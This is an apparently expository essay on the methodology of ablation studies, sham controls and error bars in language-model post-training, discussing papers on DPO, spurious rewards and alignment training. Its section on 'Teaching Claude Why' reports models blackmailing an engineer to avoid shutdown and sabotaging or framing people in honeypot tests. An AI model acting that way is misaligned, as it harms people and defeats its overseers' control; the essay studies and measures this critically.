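$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $n$ is the number of components, $S$ runs over the sets that leave out component $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score with only the components in $S$. With two components there are two orders, so A gets (2 + 12)/2 = 7 and B gets (3 + 13)/2 = 8, which add up to 15.

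*Compositional RL* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that work in teams, and gives the four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each member's shares add. These are good rules for dividing credit, but they don't predict the result of an experiment. Removing A from the full pipeline lowers the score by 12 points and adding A to the baseline raises it by 2, but no change to this pipeline produces A's Shapley value of 7. An average over possible teammates makes sense for a model that may join many teams, but a developer deciding whether to drop A from one particular pipeline needs to know that removing it loses 12 points.

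The average also depends on how the team divides the pipeline into components. Suppose B consists of a loss and a matching learning-rate schedule, and neither has any effect without the other. If the team counts them separately, A is added last in a third of the orders instead of half, and its Shapley value falls from 7 to (2 + 2 + 12)/3 ≈ 5.3, even though the measured scores haven't changed.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language-model agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (a prompt to check its own work). The study measured task performance, not aligned behaviour. On questions that require combining several facts, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and scores from 0 to 1, tool use had a Shapley value of 0.177, reflection 0.004 and planning −0.029. Reflection's value was near zero because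 it helped in some combinations and hurt in others. For example, adding it to an agent that had only tool use lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten seeds (*p* = 0.008), a harm that a developer could miss by looking only at the Shapley value.

Liu also fitted a model in which each addition has the same effect regardless of which others are present. It explains 92% of the variation, and Liu concludes that developers can assess the components independently. That conclusion goes too far, because combinations with tool use averaged 0.204 and those without it 0.043. A model that captures the effect of tool use will therefore explain most of the variation even if it is wrong about the other four components.

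The interactions in this study also show why one run per combination is risky. In the first run, structured reasoning and reflection each lowered the tool-using agent's score by about 0.07, but together they lowered it by only 0.013, which gives an interaction of 0.126. When the scores of the same four agents are averaged over ten seeds, the interaction is 0.045. An interaction combines the errors of four scores, so estimating it takes more runs than estimating the difference between two scores.

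### An early study of preference training

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) was among the first studies to separate the components of preference training in this way. It started from an SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, and varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts in turn. The algorithms compared were DPO and PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF. The overall score averages six categories from 11 benchmarks and mixes aligned behaviour, such as truthfulness and safety, with coding, reasoning and factual knowledge. The SFT model scored 56.8.

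| Component | What they compared | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | 14 datasets, all with DPO | 51.5 for the worst, 61.0 for the best |
| Algorithm | PPO instead of DPO, on five datasets | +0.7 on average, +1.2 on the best dataset |
| Reward model | 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion | 62.2 → 62.8 |
| Training prompts | More mathematics and coding prompts | 62.8 → 62.4 |

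Ivison and colleagues rank the components in the order of the table. The ranking is useful, but it partly reflects which options they tested. They tried 14 datasets but only two algorithms. Two of the datasets, both from a public chatbot-voting site, cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and 58.1. If they had included an equally poor algorithm, the choice of algorithm would have looked more important.

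The overall score also hides changes that matter for alignment. Across the five datasets, PPO was 2.9 points better than DPO at coding and 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. The difference in truthfulness depended on the dataset. PPO scored 8 points below DPO with Nectar but 2.2 points above it with UltraFeedback, the best dataset overall.

One of the paper's tables amounts to a full factorial experiment that crosses the reward model's size, the reward model's training data and the choice of prompts, with two options for each. On average across the other two factors, the larger reward model raised the overall score by 0.4 points, broader reward-model data lowered it by 1.0, and the extra prompts lowered it by 0.5. The table has no measure of variation between runs, so differences this small may be noise.

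The interaction is larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the original prompts, the larger reward model added 5 points when trained on UltraFeedback alone, but only half a point when both sizes were trained on the broader mix. The paper's abstract presents the five-point gain as the benefit of scaling up reward models, but a reader who scaled up with the broader data would probably see a much smaller gain.

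The order of importance also changed with the base model. When Ivison and colleagues repeated the recipe with Llama 3 8B, the extra prompts lowered the overall score from 65.8 to 58.9, so the lowest-ranked component had the largest effect. They describe this only as a failure to improve performance. Because they kept the same settings for the new model, the drop may come from a poorly tuned run rather than from the prompts themselves.

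### "Teaching Claude Why"

In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a fictional scenario, AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained its Claude models not to do this. The main test uses "honeypots", scenarios that give the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the opportunity 22% of the time on average.

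Kutasov and colleagues first generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test and trained the model on about 10,000 conversations in which the AI resisted the temptation to misbehave. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only to 15%. They then produced new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about ethics and openness, and deleted the instructions before training. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data lowered it to about 1%. Both sets of responses showed the model behaving well, so good behaviour in the examples can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it to the reasoning in the new responses, but the instructions may also have changed the responses' length and tone.

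Their best dataset, "difficult advice", is quite unlike the test. A user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. It matched the 1% with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The pipeline that generates it has six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, into small sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult, fairly high-stakes problem.
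3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it.
5. Generate a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude compare the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it better.

Kutasov and colleagues then left out one step at a time:

| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
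| None (the starting model) | 22% |
| Full pipeline | About 1% |
| Without step 4, rewriting the prompt | 2% |
| Without step 6, rewriting the response | 19% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that step 6 by itself "accounts for a 19x reduction in misalignment rate". There is strong evidence that the pipeline needs step 6, because without it the model hardly improves. But this result comes from removing step 6 from the full pipeline, like the removal used to attribute 12 of the 15 points to A. Step 6 works on a prompt that step 4 has improved and a response that step 5 has already steered towards the constitution, and they report no dataset that has step 6 without those two steps. The published rates are consistent with such a dataset giving a misalignment rate of either 2% or 15%. At 2%, step 6 would account for nearly all of the gain, whereas at 15%, most of the gain would depend on combining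 it with the earlier steps.

Steps 1 to 3 are needed to produce a conversation to rewrite, but steps 4, 5 and 6 can each be on or off. Of the eight possible datasets, the post gives results for three. The 22% comes from a model with no such training, so it is not a result for any of the eight. Since every dataset in the comparison includes step 5, its contribution is unknown. The contribution of step 4, the prompt rewriting, is only partly known. Leaving it out raised the rate by one point, which is within the error bars, but it might matter more in a pipeline without step 6 to repair weak responses.

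The 19-fold figure is also sensitive to small errors because its denominator is very small. If the true rate for the full pipeline were 2%, which the error bars seem to allow, the reduction would be less than tenfold. It is safer to report the change as "from 19% to about 1%".

The choice of test affected the attribution too. On the honeypots, the largest set of similar scenarios and the advice dataset performed about equally well. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of bad behaviour, and there the advice dataset did best overall. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on these held-out measures, so most of its apparent benefit was specific to the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect. Anthropic used it for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed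 anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the audit of the experimental models is better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They then compared four starting points for reinforcement learning. The first had only generic fine-tuning, the second added the constitution documents, and the other two combined the documents with more specialised fine-tuning. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the documents when the fine-tuning is generic. But no arm had the specialised fine-tuning without the documents, so the comparison can't show whether the two help each other or overlap. The post says that the improvements from its methods "stack", but this design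 shows only that adding one to another still helped.

### What else changes when a component goes

An ablation is supposed to change one thing, but removing a component often changes the rest of the pipeline too, because later stages receive a different model. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of alignment data, notes that the choice of loss affects how varied a model's outputs are, which limits what the model can explore in later training. If a team replaces the loss in an early stage and scores only the final model, it measures the loss's direct effect combined with its effects on later stages. That combined effect is the right measure for choosing a loss. To learn what the loss does in its own stage, the team should also score the model at the end of that stage.

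The remaining components may also need new settings. Developers usually tune a recipe with all its parts in place, so an ablation that keeps those settings tends to make every part look necessary. In one removal run, Khatri and colleagues replaced the CISPO loss with the older DAPO loss, which reached a similar ceiling but less efficiently. They also found DAPO much more sensitive than CISPO to a setting that limits the size of updates, so tuning might remove some of DAPO's disadvantage. A short search over the one or two settings most closely tied to the removed component would show how much, and researchers should report whether they did such a search for their removal runs.

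Data volume is easier to control, but teams often let it vary. Ivison and colleagues' 14 datasets ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 examples, so the first row of their results reflects differences in both quality and quantity. Size can't explain much of the variation in scores, since a dataset of 9,270 examples scored almost the same as one of 158,530. When they compared algorithms, they cut the larger datasets to 60,908 examples. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of their dataset comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations in each and got similar results. That rules out the number of conversations as the cause, but if rewriting makes responses longer, the model still trains on more tokens.

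Replacing a component can isolate the effect of its content where removing it can't. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) adapted the advice-and-stories method to open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They generated about 18,000 documents from Claude's constitution and a similar number from a handbook on careful work that says nothing about values, using almost the same pipeline for both. They trained small add-ons to the models on each set. The two sets had the same format and about the same amount of text, so the difference in results comes mostly from what the source document says.

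The handbook itself made the models refuse less often and made them easier to jailbreak (trick into giving harmful answers), so the constitution's advantage is larger against the handbook arm than against the original model. The comparison with the handbook arm isolates the effect of the constitution's content, but a developer who wants to know what the whole procedure would do for a model needs the comparison with the original.

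## Testing with sham components and other base models

Removing a component usually removes more than its supposed active ingredient. If a team leaves reinforcement learning out of its pipeline, the comparison model misses the reward, but also hundreds of weight updates and any chance to learn where to put its answer for the grading script to find it. Any of these could have produced the gain. Medical researchers face the same problem, since patients often improve after any treatment, so they give the control group a pill with no drug in it. A sham component likewise keeps the training steps, the answer format and the compute, and removes only the supposed cause.

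### Training on coin tosses

The simplest sham reward is a coin toss. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with the GRPO algorithm and changed only the rule that gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows the gains on MATH-500 from a starting score of 49.4%, as reported in the paper and in the team's first blog post, whose figures Interconnects reproduced.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain in the paper | Gain in the blog post |
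|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer is right | 29.1 | 24.6 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 23.2 |
| Incorrect | it matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 | 21.2 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 | 15.8 |
| Format only | it puts any answer in a box | 13.8 | 19.8 |

(The gains quoted earlier for correct and format rewards come from Graphcore's summary, which differs slightly from the paper itself.)

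The format sham did better than the random sham in the blog post but worse in the paper. Even within the paper, the order changed during training, with the format sham ahead by 71.4% to 65.0% after 150 steps. The ranking of the shams is therefore unreliable, but the finding that every sham produced a large gain is much more reliable.

Comparing two trained arms also avoids the problem of understated starting scores, because an error in the starting score adds the same amount to both gains. Correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points whatever the untrained model's true score was. But the lead depends on which sham the team picks. It is 5.0 points over incorrect rewards and 15.3 over format rewards. The comparison with incorrect rewards also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because that arm trained on different data, using only problems that the model usually got wrong.

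The sham rewards did much worse on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The spurious rewards also did worse on other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained from most of the rewards, but the Llama and OLMo models nearly always stayed flat or got worse under the spurious ones. Testing only on Qwen could therefore have made almost any reward look like a success.

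### Why a meaningless reward can raise a score

Shao and colleagues point to the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before any reinforcement learning, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained code, although the model could not run it and wrote out a predicted output instead. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Under random rewards, the share of responses with code rose to 95.6%.

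This correlation has some experimental support. When the team forced every response to open with a sentence proposing to use Python, the untrained model's score rose by 15.0 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6. When they withheld the reward from any response containing Python, format rewards stopped helping. But incorrect rewards still worked just as well on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation. The team suggests that training also reduced pointless repetition.

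A habit explains what the training brought out, but not how a coin toss could bring out anything. GRPO has the model write a group of responses to each prompt, 16 in this case, and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Policy-gradient training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With random rewards, the advantage averages zero for every response, so the updates should cancel out.

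The upward and downward pushes may fail to cancel because GRPO clips its updates. Once a token's probability is more than 20% above its value at the start of the round, clipping blocks further upward pushes but not downward ones. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, but one that starts at 0.85 would reach it only at 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never blocks its upward pushes. The model would then drift towards whatever it was already likely to write. Shao and colleagues adopt this as their main explanation in their 2026 revision.

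Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the idea by changing the algorithm. RLoo and REBEL, which follow the true gradient of the reward more closely, improved a 7B Qwen math model's performance under correct rewards and left its performance unchanged under random ones. GRPO raised performance with one random seed and lowered it with another. They then tried a two-armed bandit, a toy problem in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between two options, and gave both options the same average payoff. GRPO came to favour whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the standard policy-gradient method, did not. A bandit has no pretraining and no test questions, so the bias must come from the algorithm. The toy problem can't show that the bias is big enough to produce a 21-point gain, and GRPO's drop in performance with one seed is a reason to doubt that it is.

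Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens, and random rewards often improved the model with clipping switched off. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is limited evidence against the clipping explanation because it compares absolute sizes. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages out to zero over many steps, while a small bias in a constant direction accumulates. The improvements without clipping are better evidence, but Shao and colleagues also saw some and attributed them to chance.

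Chen and colleagues suggest instead that strong models benefit because random rewards harmfully mislabel fewer of their responses. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is $n(G-n)/G$, which shrinks as $n$ approaches $G$. But correct rewards would have given only this much signal, so random rewards lose all of it on average, and the expected push towards correct responses is still zero. Their account can explain why strong models train more steadily, but I don't see how it explains a gain.

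The remaining explanation is that the model had seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, Qwen's completion rate was zero. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards produced at best small and unstable gains.

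*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internals of the model that Shao and colleagues trained on spurious rewards and reports signs of memorisation. It finds the same pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo.

Qwen's training data clearly included much of MATH-500, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't prove that this exposure caused the gains. Besides being new to the model, long chains of arithmetic are a different kind of task from competition problems, and the experiment used a different reward, which gave partial credit for nearly correct answers.

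These explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. *Reasoning or Memorization?* itself uses the clipping bias to explain how random rewards bring out memorised answers. An algorithm that favours likely text would amplify code, remembered solutions and a familiar answer format. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, still treat the question as open. Even Qwen models don't always gain from noise. In an experiment the survey describes, Qwen2.5-7B, trained with PPO, reached 72% on MATH-500 when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, but learned nothing at 50%, where the reward carries no information.

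### Which models and tasks show the effect

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, propose a more general condition: shams work when the model can already do the task. They measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, which can be high even if a single attempt usually fails. They trained two models with several rewards and tested them on mathematics and logic. Here are some of the changes in score, in percentage points:

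| Model and test | Start | Correct | Random | Incorrect | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | +30.2 | +16.7 | +16.2 | +14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | +55.2 | +26.4 | +33.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | +41.1 | +8.7 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2 | +17.5 | −12.5 | −14.9 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | +6.1 | −5.7 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
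| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | +15.6 | +8.8 | +9.6 | +8.4 |

The most important rows are those for Operation, part of a logic benchmark called KOR-Bench. Neither model could complete a single truncated question from Operation, yet both have a high pass@k on it. Both gained from random and incorrect rewards, which is good evidence that a sham can work even if the model hasn't memorised the test. For Llama, all three shams gave about the same gain, so some effect of training that they share was probably enough to produce it.

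The condition isn't a reliable rule. Random rewards added 8.7 points on SynLogic, a set of puzzles on which the paper classes Qwen as weak. Incorrect rewards lowered both models' scores on another part of KOR-Bench, where the paper classes both as strong.

The MATH-500 rows also show how much a sham can change a comparison between models. Correct rewards raised Qwen's score by 30.2 points and Llama's by 6.1, a fivefold difference. Their advantage over random rewards was nearly the same for both models, at 13.5 points for Qwen and 11.8 for Llama. Neither measure is sufficient alone. Random rewards made Llama worse, so the 11.8 points include harm done by the sham, and a developer who starts from the untrained Llama would gain only 6.1.

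Even this comparison changes both the model family and the training stage, because the Qwen model is a base model and the Llama model has already had instruction training. Training stage can matter within one family. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained very little from the procedure that greatly improved the base version. But Shao and colleagues tested Llama with and without instruction training and found no reliable benefit from spurious rewards in either case, so training stage doesn't explain the whole difference between families.

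The effects of ordinary training techniques also depend on the starting model. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several techniques separately in one codebase. They measured the mathematical accuracy of base and "aligned" (already post-trained) versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Technique | Where it helped | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the upper clipping limit | Aligned models | Base models, which sometimes got worse |
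| Averaging the loss over tokens instead of responses | Base models | Aligned models, which mostly did better with the average over responses |
| Leaving the standard deviation out of the advantage | Easy training problems | Hard ones, where it made little difference |
| Ignoring over-long responses in training | A limit of about 8,000 tokens | A limit of about 20,000 |

Two papers could therefore report opposite results for the same technique and both be right. Given the last row, the six points attributed to the filter for over-long responses in DAPO's ablation may hold only for a similar length limit. Liu and colleagues' own guidelines may likewise hold only for Qwen models, the only family they tested.

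### Choosing the sham and wording the claim

Shao and colleagues recommend spurious-reward baselines as diagnostic controls, along with tests on different model families. One of their runs took about a day on eight GPUs, so at that scale a sham arm is cheap. A team could proceed as follows:

1. Before training, list what the new component changes besides the supposed cause, such as the number of updates, the answer format or the text the model sees.
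2. Choose a sham that keeps those things, and write down the choice and the stopping point. A team that chooses afterwards can pick whichever sham did worst, which in the Spurious Rewards experiments would have tripled the apparent value of correct answers from 5.0 points to 15.3.
3. Score the untrained model, the sham arm and the real arm under the same conditions. The untrained model shows whether the sham was really inert.
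4. Repeat all three on at least one other model family, at the same stage of training, and include a test written after the models' training data ended.
5. Name the base model, the test and the sham in the claim.

*Mirage or Method?* supports the claim that correct rewards beat random ones on MATH-500 by 13.5 points with Qwen2.5-7B and by 11.8 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A reader using a third model needs these details, which "correct rewards improve reasoning" would leave out. Testing on two model families can reveal that a method doesn't generalize, but it can't establish that the method works on all models.

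### Shams for alignment data

All of the random-reward experiments above measured accuracy in mathematics or logic, so we can't infer from them how much a sham component would raise a score for honesty or harmlessness. It could raise those scores too, because a pretrained model may also have good behaviour that almost any further training would bring out.

To make a sham version of training documents that describe a model's values, a team could remove the values and keep the rest. Lowet and Kurzeja's handbook on careful work is close to this, but it also changes the subject matter. A tighter sham would start from the constitution documents themselves. Suppose one describes an AI giving a user unwelcome news and explains why honesty matters. One version could keep the scene and the honest answer but replace the explanation with neutral detail of the same length, to test whether the stated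 reasons matter. Another could also replace the honest answer, to test whether the documents teach any values at all. Someone should then read the shams and try to guess the missing values, because if they can, the shams still contain the supposed cause.

A team can randomize preference data by swapping the chosen and rejected labels on a random half of the pairs. The model trains on the same text for the same number of steps, but the labels no longer express a consistent preference. Blank and colleagues reversed all the labels and showed that the direction of the preference affects sycophancy. Random swaps would show how much the sycophancy rate changes when the labels favor no direction. They may barely change the model, though, so a team might add a sham with a consistent but irrelevant preference, or a reward for length alone.

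The same approach could settle part of what "Teaching Claude Why" left open. Leaving out the step in which Claude rewrites each response to fit the constitution removes both the second look at the constitution and the second draft. A sham step would have Claude rewrite each response for clarity, without seeing the constitution again. If misalignment still fell to about 1%, as it did with the real step, the second draft would explain the improvement. If it stayed near 19%, as it did without the step, that would be much better evidence that the step works because Claude compares the response with the constitution.

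## Telling a real difference from noise and selection

Even with a well-chosen sham or ablation, each score is only one draw, and repeating the whole experiment would give somewhat different numbers. Scores vary with which prompts the benchmark's makers picked, randomness in the model's responses, the training seed, and the LLM judge, which may give different verdicts on the same response. Hardware and software can also shift scores, and correcting a judge for its known errors adds uncertainty.

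### What an error bar covers

The standard error estimates how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. For yes-or-no grading it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the share of successes and $n$ the number of prompts. The AIME mathematics competition has 30 questions a year, so one answer is worth 3.3 points, and near 40% accuracy the standard error is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/30}$, or about 9 points. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, near a 50% win rate, it is about 1.8 points. (AlpacaEval averages probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, which makes the true figure somewhat smaller.) A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so about 18 points for AIME and 3.5 for AlpacaEval.

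The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on DROP, a reading test where they aren't because many questions share each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. A safety test that consists of many variations on a few scenarios would have the same problem.

An error bar also covers only what varied when the team computed it:

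| How the team got the error bar | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across prompts, with one response and one verdict for each | Prompts, response sampling, repeated judging | Training seeds |
| Several evaluations of one trained model on the same prompts | Response sampling, repeated judging | Prompts, training seeds |
| Several training runs, all scored on the same prompts | Training seeds, plus response sampling and judging if those vary | Prompts |

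Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example of why error bars from rerunning the same test can mislead. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, another gets 52, and both give the same answers every time. Rerunning the test gives an error bar of zero, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of responses, publish uncertainty intervals with their results. According to Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, these intervals reflect only the sampling of items and treat the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt as fixed. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small.

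### How much judges, responses and training runs vary

Noise from rerunning the judge usually matters least. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had judges grade the same responses ten times at temperature 0, a setting many people expect to produce identical verdicts. Between any two runs, the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. These changes largely averaged out, and the same models filled the top five places every time. The limited number of prompts added more uncertainty. Six of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ten-model Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate, and a perfectly consistent judge would not have reduced that number. Consistency varied widely among the other judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed nearly 10% of its AlpacaEval verdicts.

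Scores usually vary more when the model generates a new response than when the same response is judged again. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), the variance from generating new responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from judging the same response again. A team with money for extra evaluation should therefore usually spend it on new responses.

Training seeds can matter more than either, and several studies of aligned behaviour have measured their effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on a general instruction dataset. In the most extreme case, its harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, though random sampling of the responses contributed to the gap. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with two seeds per recipe. On one test, the rate at which the model refused harmless requests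 differed by up to 8 points between seeds, while the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests never differed by more than 2.3. So the seed can affect one behaviour much more than another in the same model. The training method may also matter. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the standard deviation of a political-preference score over three seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, and was generally lower with DPO.

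Retraining takes a lot of compute, so teams often repeat a less demanding step instead, such as sampling responses. *SHARD* (2026), which trains models to be both safe and helpful, sampled five sets of responses from the same trained model and found that the win rate varied by a few points. The paper acknowledges that this does not replace retraining with several seeds.

The number of training runs a team needs in each arm follows from a standard formula:

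$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ is the gain the team wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement-learning post-training, measured a $\sigma$ of about 5 points. At that $\sigma$, a team needs 16 seeds per arm to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain. With a $\sigma$ of 1 point, four seeds per arm would be roughly enough for the 2-point gain, so measuring $\sigma$ is worth doing before planning anything else.

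### Comparing arms on the same prompts

If both arms respond to the same prompts, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and the difference between them changes less. For scores $A$ and $B$ on each prompt,

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B).$$

Suppose two arms are scored on separate sets of 805 prompts, and each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. The difference between the scores then has a standard error of 2.5 points. If both arms use the same prompts and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.8 points. Separate sets would need to be twice as large to give the same precision. A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for tests with right and wrong answers. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's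 score.

To benefit from this, the team has to compute the difference on each prompt and then the standard error of those differences. Comparing two published scores, each with its own error bar, loses this advantage.

Averaging several responses to each prompt helps further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the gap between two typical models must be 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and only 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, two responses per question cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number could cut it by more than two-thirds. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between responses into variation between questions,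 which averaging can't remove.

None of this reduces the noise from training. Five training runs scored on 1,000 prompts each produce 5,000 verdicts but only five observations of the training method. Treating the verdicts as 5,000 observations of the method, which Krishnamachari calls pseudoreplication, can make error bars far too small.

### Why interactions take four times as many runs

Suppose a team trains all four combinations of two components, with $n$ runs of each and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs. Write $\bar y_0$, $\bar y_A$, $\bar y_B$ and $\bar y_{AB}$ for the four average scores. Each has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The effect of A, averaged over B being absent and present, is

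$$\frac{\bar y_A + \bar y_{AB}}{2} - \frac{\bar y_0 + \bar y_B}{2}.$$

In the averaged main effect, each score has a weight of one half, so the variance is $4 \times \tfrac14 \times \sigma^2/n = \sigma^2/n$. In the interaction, $\bar y_{AB} - \bar y_A - \bar y_B + \bar y_0$, each score has a weight of one, so the variance is $4\sigma^2/n$ and the standard error is twice as large. Since a standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, detecting an interaction of the same size as a main effect takes four times as many runs.

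If $\sigma$ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point main effect takes 8 runs of each combination, or 32 runs in total, and detecting a 5-point interaction takes 128. Detecting an interaction half as large as the main effect takes 16 times as many runs. Most teams can't do that many, so they should report a small study's interaction with its error bar rather than claim that the components don't interact.

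### Twenty variants of DPO

Li's controlled study, from March 2026, is a good test of these ideas because its best-known conclusion is that most differences between methods are noise. It comprises about 240 training runs in one codebase, all starting from Qwen2.5 Instruct models. The main test was GSM8K, with 1,319 problems, so the results concern mathematical accuracy. In 100 of the runs, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and 19 other preference losses, using five seeds each. These are some of the results:

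| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| Hinge | 49.9 | 2.4 | +0.1 | 0.94 |
| Plain DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two losses were equal. The usual threshold is 0.05, but 19 tests at that threshold would produce about one false positive on average if no loss differed from DPO. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and gives 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. Li concluded that developers can safely use plain DPO.

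The correction for multiple tests is legitimate. ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO missed the corrected threshold, but that isn't evidence that the two methods are equal. Calculated from the published figures, the ordinary 95% interval for the lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points, and an interval that allows for all 19 tests runs from roughly −2 to +10. The data are therefore consistent with no advantage and with a large one. AlphaPO scored eight points below DPO and also missed the threshold, so the test can fail to detect very large differences.

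Li says that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point. But by the formula above, detecting that difference with DPO's standard deviation of 2.3 takes 81 seeds per arm. Five seeds can reliably detect a difference of about 4 points before the correction and 5.5 after it, and with so few runs the true thresholds are slightly higher.

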